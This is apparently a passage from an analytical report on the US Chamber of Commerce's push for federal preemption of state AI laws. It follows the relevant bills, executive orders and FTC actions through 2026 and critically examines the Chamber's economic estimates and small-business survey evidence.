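In June, the Chamber reassured critics that discrimination law would remain in force. In October, it weakened that reply further by asking for an intent standard, which would make discrimination claims involving AI harder to win. The two positions are consistent, since intentional discrimination would remain illegal. But an applicant who relied on the reassurance would have had less protection if the Chamber had got both the moratorium and the intent standard.

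The Senate voted on July 1, 2025, to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Supporters of preemption tried again that year with the annual defense bill. Congress removed a nearly identical provision from that bill after state legislators, attorneys general and the public objected, according to Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a letter from a coalition of advocacy groups.

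### The executive order and the White House framework

President Trump then acted without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, directing the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for federal broadband program funds not used to build networks. This funding condition revived the idea behind the Senate moratorium, but on a smaller scale. The order also required the FTC to explain when federal law against deceptive practices preempts state laws "that require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models," as quoted by the technology think tank TechFreedom (2026).

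Trump's order does not repeal any state law. The task force has to persuade a court that a law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law, and until then the state can usually keep enforcing it. The funding condition gives states a reason to change their laws but does not force them to. Alan Butler, the head of EPIC, wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws." A later president could also revoke the order, as Trump revoked Biden's.

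These limits help explain the Chamber's response. The Justice Department might one day defeat a state's law in court, but a business cannot safely ignore that law in the meantime. In a statement the Chamber published the same day, Crenshaw praised Trump for dealing with the patchwork but called it essential for Congress to pass a federal framework that would "make permanent a clear, consistent national policy."

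On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress recommendations for a law that would set a "minimally burdensome national standard." Bradley welcomed them that day as a vision for preventing "a 50-state patchwork," according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). He promised to work with both parties but did not say which duties the standard should impose. EPIC called the recommendations "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems." Within about a week, Democratic senators Brian Schatz and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to repeal the executive order and protect states' federal funds, according to the Office of Sen. Chris Murphy. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, concluded that preemption would need a bipartisan compromise regardless of the president's order.

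### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, attempted such a compromise. With two more members of each party, they released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call (2026) reported that it would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. In return, the largest developers would have had to meet federal transparency and audit requirements, which DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists among the draft's main provisions.

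Industry, labor and civil-society groups opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). State lawmakers feared losing their power to deal with AI's worst effects, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). The coalition behind the Demand Progress letter supported the draft's transparency rules and its money for worker training, but said Congress could pass those without "a federal ban on state regulation of AI." Obernolte and Trahan answered that businesses and the public both needed uniform rules, and that only a bipartisan bill would last.

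On July 23, Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers would have to publish plans for managing risk, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The secretary of commerce could also restrict a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. Each violation of such an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per day, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

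The July version would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers for transparency, outside audits and incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover these subjects. States could still apply their general laws, protect minors, set terms for their own purchases of AI, and regulate the businesses and people who use it. The bill would therefore do little for an employer that uses the Ohio firm's hiring software, because the employer would still have to follow State A's notice rule and State B's audit rule. It would also leave most of Colorado's SB 26-189 in place.

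On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that changes the clause to floor preemption, which would leave more protective state laws in force. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, so it is unclear how a court or agency would decide which of two laws is more protective if, for example, the state's required faster incident reports but less thorough audits.

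The Chamber does not appear to have publicly supported or opposed the draft, the FRONTIER Act or the November revision. Durbin made the general case for a national standard to a House subcommittee on June 30, after the draft was released but before the bill was introduced. The FRONTIER Act would give the Chamber some uniformity, but through methods it has resisted: the Chamber objected to computing thresholds in 2024, and its Commission declined to recommend mandatory outside audits. The revised version would also let states add duties, which the Chamber opposes in privacy law. Those conflicts might explain its silence, but it may equally have been negotiating in private or giving priority to other bills.

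### The FTC's proposal and the Senate's bills on children

On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed the policy statement that Trump had ordered. It said it would use its power over unfair and deceptive practices against AI companies that distort their systems' answers toward undisclosed goals, including ideological ones, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). The FTC also said that a law like Colorado's original AI Act is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. Implied preemption means that federal law overrides a state law even though Congress never said it would, for example because a company cannot obey both. On this theory, a state that made a developer alter accurate outputs to avoid unequal results would be requiring the developer to deceive users.

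EPIC (2026) replied that the FTC had not shown how obeying a state law deceives anyone, and that it has no authority to preempt state laws. In March, before the proposal came out, TechFreedom had argued that none of the FTC's AI consumer protection cases appeared to have been decided on the merits, so the agency had no settled law on AI to summarize and a statement would be its own interpretation of the FTC Act. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) also filed a joint comment with the attorneys general of 19 other states and the District of Columbia.

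The Chamber does not appear to have commented on the proposal, though it had an obvious interest in doing so because the FTC offered a way around state AI laws without a new act of Congress. But the FTC's theory would also let an agency decide a major question on its own, which Quaadman had warned against in 2023. The same month as the proposal, the Chamber asked Colorado's attorney general to soften the rules for SB 26-189, a request premised on the law taking effect.

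When the Senate Commerce Committee considered bills on children's online safety on August 5, Crenshaw wrote to the committee, repeating the Chamber's requests for a single national standard and no private lawsuits and asking for clear duties for companies, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). He said a general privacy law such as the SECURE Data Act would be better, but did not endorse or oppose any of the children's bills by name. The committee approved four of them by voice vote, including the Youth AI Privacy Act, the CHATBOT Act and a bill on AI toys, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* (2026).

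### Where preemption stands in December 2026

Congress has not passed a general law preempting state AI rules. The FTC's statement was still a proposal in late November, and Colorado replaced SB 205 before a court ruled on the federal challenge to it. As of September, the FRONTIER Act had not advanced past its first referral to House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

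Democrats will then control both chambers of Congress. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state AI laws to survive the change in control but thinks the change could lead to a federal standard. If the new majority takes up Trahan's revised bill, the Chamber will have to decide whether to support a national standard that states can exceed.

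## How strong is its evidence that state AI laws cost jobs and growth?

The Chamber's surveys show that many small businesses worry about state technology laws, and research on privacy law suggests that strict rules can be costly. The Chamber's estimates of lost jobs and GDP are much weaker evidence. They come from an economic model run with assumptions about how much harm Colorado's SB 205 would do, and they are for a scenario in which every state has the same strict law rather than a patchwork of different ones.

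### The Colorado study

The Chamber's national estimate builds on a study of SB 205 by the Common Sense Institute (2025), a research group founded by business and community leaders. *Unintended Costs* (Young, McKennie and Hereford, 2025) used software from Regional Economic Models, Inc. (REMI), which simulates how a state's industries buy from one another, hire workers and compete with other states. The user runs one forecast without the new law and another with a change the law might cause, such as higher costs for hospitals. The user has to decide how large that change is. The model then calculates how it spreads as hospitals raise prices or cut staff, laid-off workers spend less in local shops, and some business moves to other states. The difference between the two forecasts is the estimated effect of the law.

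Young and colleagues modeled SB 205 as a 1% increase in production costs in finance, real estate, health care, education, insurance and legal services. The model projected about 40,000 fewer jobs, nearly $7 billion less output and just over $4 billion less GDP in 2030. They called 1% "highly conservative" and said they had little data and wanted to show what even a minimal burden could do. They did not derive the figure from what companies would spend on the law's assessments and notices.

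A 1% cost is large by the study's own figures. The study cites an estimate from the research firm Gartner that companies spend about 1.5% of their operating expenses on human resources. If operating expenses and production costs are roughly the same, complying with SB 205 would have cost a typical hospital or bank two-thirds as much as its HR department.

The authors also ran scenarios with other starting assumptions, and the results range from a few hundred jobs to tens of thousands.

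| What the authors assumed | Jobs lost in 2030 | GDP lost in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Venture capital investment grows 17% less | 328 | $61 million |
| Venture capital investment grows 39.6% less | 764 | $143 million |
| Employers spend 10% more on HR technology | 1,480 | $171 million |
| The technology sector adds about 40% less to growth | 30,359 | $5.5 billion |
| Production costs rise 1% in six fields | About 40,000 | Over $4 billion |

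The venture capital figures come from research on Europe after the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. The authors got from 764 jobs to 30,359 by applying the European fall in money raised per deal to everything Colorado's technology sector contributes to growth. An opinion piece in The Colorado Sun, *Colorado’s AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026), gives the larger result, $5.5 billion and 30,000 jobs, as one estimate of what the law put at risk.

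### From Colorado to the whole country

In November 2025, Crenshaw and Richards (2025) published two national scenarios based on the institute's method. In the smaller one, a law like SB 205 in every state slows small businesses' investment in AI by 0.17%, and the country loses 92,000 jobs. In the larger one, productivity falls by 1%, so the country loses up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in GDP by 2030.

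The Chamber did not explain the 0.17% cut, which looks too small to cause so much damage. If small businesses invested $100 billion a year in AI, a 0.17% cut would be $170 million, or less than $2,000 for each lost job. A cut of 17%, the figure from the European research, would be $17 billion, or about $185,000 per job, which is more plausible. The Chamber may have misplaced a decimal point or entered something broader than small-business AI investment into the model.

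The larger scenario has a more serious problem because it depends on an assumed loss of productivity. Crenshaw and Richards wrote that the institute "projects a 1% decline in productivity" in Colorado, but the institute borrowed that figure from *The $38 Billion Mistake*, a study of Florida by Longe (2025) for the James Madison Institute, a think tank. Longe "assumed that businesses would become 1% less efficient" because regulation would keep them from using AI well. Young and colleagues acknowledged that this was an assumption and described it as missed growth rather than a decline, so a firm that would have become 3% more productive might improve by only 2%. They then calculated what the same loss would do to Colorado. The Chamber presented this hypothetical as a forecast and extended it to the whole country.

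### Checking the arithmetic

The institute's headline figures work out to about $175,000 in lost output for each lost job in Colorado, while the Chamber's larger scenario works out to about $75,000 in lost GDP for each lost job nationally. Most of the gap comes from comparing different measures. Output counts all sales, including those between businesses, so it counts a baker's flour once when the mill sells it and again in the price of the bread. GDP counts only the value added at each stage. Measured in GDP, Colorado's loss is a little over $100,000 per job.

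The rest of the gap is harder to explain. The Colorado figure comes from higher costs in six fields, while the national one comes from lower productivity. But lower productivity should raise the GDP loss per job, because people who keep their jobs also produce less. Longe's Florida results, which come from a different model, show a loss of about $700,000 per job.

The Chamber's figures imply that the average remaining worker would produce slightly more, even though its scenario starts from workers producing less. The loss of 713,000 jobs would be more than 0.3% of US employment, including the self-employed, but the $53.7 billion loss would be only about 0.15% of the GDP that the Congressional Budget Office projects for 2030. The job figure might come from a different year than the GDP figure, or might add up losses over several years. The Chamber does not appear to have published the inputs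 or yearly results needed to check this.

Crenshaw paired the "quarter million jobs" in the Chamber's 2026 priorities with a loss of over $50 billion in GDP and gave no source for either figure. The GDP figure fits the larger scenario, but the job figure is about a third of that scenario's 713,000 and nearly three times the smaller scenario's 92,000. The new figures work out to about $200,000 of GDP per job, which is more believable than the old ratio, so the Chamber may have rerun or corrected its estimate. It has not publicly explained the change.

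### One law in fifty states

In both scenarios, every state adopts SB 205. The Ohio firm that sells hiring software would then face one set of duties, not a patchwork. A federal law with the same duties would cost about as much. To measure the cost of a patchwork, economists would have to compare fifty different laws with a single, equally strict law, and the Chamber has not done this.

Applying the law in every state should also change the model's results. Young and colleagues explain that in REMI, lower productivity at first raises employment, because firms need more people to do the same work. Jobs disappear later, as business moves to more productive states. If every state had the same law, no state would gain that advantage and business could only move abroad, so a large national job loss is harder to explain.

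A better argument about patchworks is that a company that obeys the strictest state law may still break another, so it has to spend time and money on each. Neither scenario tests this argument. Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) quotes Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who points out that state privacy laws follow different models. By contrast, Crenshaw and Richards wrote that national businesses are "effectively bound by the most restrictive state laws." If that were the whole problem, most of the cost would come from the strictest law, and the number of different laws would matter much less.

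Nobody can check the forecasts against events, because Colorado replaced SB 205 before it took effect. Companies can still change their plans in anticipation of a law. According to The Colorado Sun, a 2026 report from the Colorado Chamber Foundation found that SB 205's passage had helped drive technology companies out of the state. Testing that claim would require comparing Colorado with similar states that had no such law, since companies also move because of taxes, wages and housing costs.

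### What the small-business surveys measured

C_TEC's other main evidence is the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Empowering Small Business*, a yearly online survey by Teneo Research of businesses with fewer than 250 employees. The 2024 edition covered 1,100 businesses, with extra respondents in eight states, and the 2025 edition covered 3,870. The Chamber does not appear to have published a 2026 edition, and Durbin was still using the 2025 results in June 2026, according to TechInformed.

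These samples are large, but that does not make them representative. Both editions' descriptions of their methods omit how Teneo found the businesses and whether it weighted the answers to match the country. In the 2025 sample, 37% of businesses used a cryptocurrency or stablecoin platform and 58% used generative AI, which suggests that the sample leaned toward firms that like new technology. A year later, a separate survey by the U.S. Chamber Foundation, the Chamber's charitable affiliate, found that 43% of businesses with two to nine employees used AI. Most small businesses with employees are about that size. The two surveys asked different questions, so the lower figure is only a sign that the 2025 sample may not be representative.

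The Chamber's best-known result, that 65% of small businesses fear the cost of conflicting state AI laws, up from 51% in 2024, comes from a broader question. Teneo asked whether businesses worried that following other states' differing rules on "privacy, AI, and technology" would raise their legal and compliance costs, so a business worried only about privacy law would have agreed too. Respondents also tend to agree with survey statements, and this one came without an opposing view. The result is decent evidence that concern is common and probably rising, but it does not show how much the laws cost or how many of these businesses have to follow them.

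The claim that a third would scale back AI is a misreading. The survey described rules on disclosure, risk assessment and human oversight, and asked how they would affect the business's use of AI. Respondents could choose several answers:

| Answer in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|
| AI would get more expensive | 33% |
| We would use fewer types of AI platforms | 29% |
| We would use AI for fewer tasks | 28% |
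| We would be less likely to use AI | 21% |

Crenshaw and Richards wrote that one-third of businesses would scale down their use of AI and "another fifth" would be less likely to use it at all. But the 33% figure was the share that expected higher costs, as IPWatchdog's *U.S. Chamber Report* (2025) reported when the survey came out. The fifth may also include many of the businesses that gave the other answers. More than a third might have chosen at least one of the two answers about using less AI, but the Chamber did not publish that total.

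The Chamber also emphasized that fewer than a third of businesses were well prepared for such rules, but that counts only the 31% who answered "very well." Another 55% answered "fairly well," up from 38% a year earlier, so most of the businesses thought they could cope. Yet 95% expected some difficulty, most often in keeping up with new requirements.

Legal worries also keep fewer businesses from using AI than the raw percentages suggest. Only businesses that did not use AI answered the question. In 2024, 25% of them cited legal or compliance concerns, but they made up 60% of the sample, so the figure is about 15% of all the businesses surveyed. In 2025, the share rose to 28%, but there were fewer non-users, so the overall figure fell to about 12%. "Legal or compliance issues" could also mean copyright or client confidentiality, which would remain a concern even if Congress preempted every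 state AI law.

Finally, the Chamber reports that 82% of small businesses using AI had added workers over the past year, but this does not show that AI caused the hiring. Growing businesses have more money to try new tools, and AI use is highest in technology and finance. Over half of the AI users had started within the past year, so they may have done some of their hiring before they adopted it. Businesses using more technologies were also not consistently more likely to grow. Sales rose at 86% of businesses using two or three technologies, but at 82% of those using six or more.

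Records of what businesses do would be better evidence than their expectations. JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) tracks small firms' payments to AI services from 2019 through 2025. Researchers could use such data to see whether spending slows in a state after it adopts an AI law, compared with spending by similar businesses elsewhere.

### The $16,000 compliance bill

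Crenshaw and Richards also wrote that new California rules would cost the state's small businesses nearly $16,000 a year. The rules, from the California Privacy Protection Agency, cover cybersecurity audits and privacy risk assessments as well as automated decisions, so AI accounts for only part of the cost. The agency acknowledged in its *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* that small businesses would be affected.

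But the $16,000 figure cannot apply to California's small businesses in general. The agency put the total cost to businesses of all sizes at $4.835 billion over ten years, or about $480 million a year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025). Even if small businesses paid all of it, only about 30,000 of the roughly four million in the state could be paying $16,000 each.

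California's privacy law mostly applies to businesses with revenue above about $26 million a year, those that handle large amounts of personal data, and those that earn most of their money by selling it. A local coffee shop, the Chamber's example of a business that hesitates to use AI across state lines, would usually fall outside the law. For a small business that the law does cover, the Chamber's $16,000 figure may be a fair estimate, but the Chamber did not identify the calculation behind it. If the figure comes from the original *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024), it is also out of date, because that assessment studied an earlier and broader draft.

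The agency's revisions do support one of the Chamber's arguments. The agency had estimated a total cost of $9.725 billion before it narrowed the rules in May 2025, so California halved the expected cost through more careful drafting, without federal preemption.

### Bill counts and the $600 billion estimate

The Chamber often illustrates the patchwork of state laws with the more than 1,100 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025, but most of those bills failed. In *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 bills introduced and 131 enacted. New York legislators introduced 131 bills and passed five. The data dates from July 2025, so it omits later laws such as California's SB 53.

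Many of the bills would also have placed few direct duties on private businesses. The largest group in the University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025*, with 223 bills, concerned AI in the public sector. Young and colleagues cited a count by the International Association of Privacy Professionals in which only four states had a broad AI law, while over 40 had laws on narrower subjects such as deepfakes. But even a few broad laws in large states can affect businesses nationwide.

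CCIA went further than the Chamber and estimated that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue. CCIA started from a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI would raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035. It then attributed the entire gain to preemption. This implies that AI would add nothing to GDP if states kept their laws, although CCIA argued only that those laws would slow adoption.

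The other $39 billion is savings on federal contracts, which CCIA calculated by assuming that preemption would increase AI adoption by 20%. If it had made a similar assumption for tax revenue, the $561 billion would have fallen to roughly $100 billion. Broadband Breakfast noted that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The Chamber's $53.7 billion estimate is much smaller, but both groups assumed the effect they needed to measure.

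### Evidence from privacy law, and the missing benefits

The best evidence for the Chamber's broader concern comes from research on the GDPR. Truth on the Market cites a 2022 study that found 33% fewer new apps than expected in the European market after the law took effect, and Young and colleagues used research that found a fall in venture capital. These studies measured changes after a real law, so they are more informative than the Chamber's forecast. But because the GDPR is a single law for the whole European Union, they suggest that strict rules can discourage new products even when the rules are uniform. A national AI standard would therefore help businesses only if its duties were also reasonable.

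Compliance spending alone can understate such losses because it leaves out products, such as apps, that are never built. The Cato Institute argues that the cost of state AI rules also includes whatever businesses would have produced with the money and time they spend complying.

The same estimates leave out the benefits of regulation. Young and colleagues noted that they generally did not study effects on consumers, and Crenshaw and Richards did not subtract any benefit from the national losses they estimated. The California Privacy Protection Agency expects its rules to make businesses more open about how they use personal data and give people more control over it, benefits that are hard to express in dollars. Other benefits could affect the economy directly. If State B's audit found that the Ohio firm's software was rejecting qualified women, employers could fix it and hire better workers,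 and the women would earn more. No independent study appears to have weighed such gains against the compliance costs of a broad state AI law.
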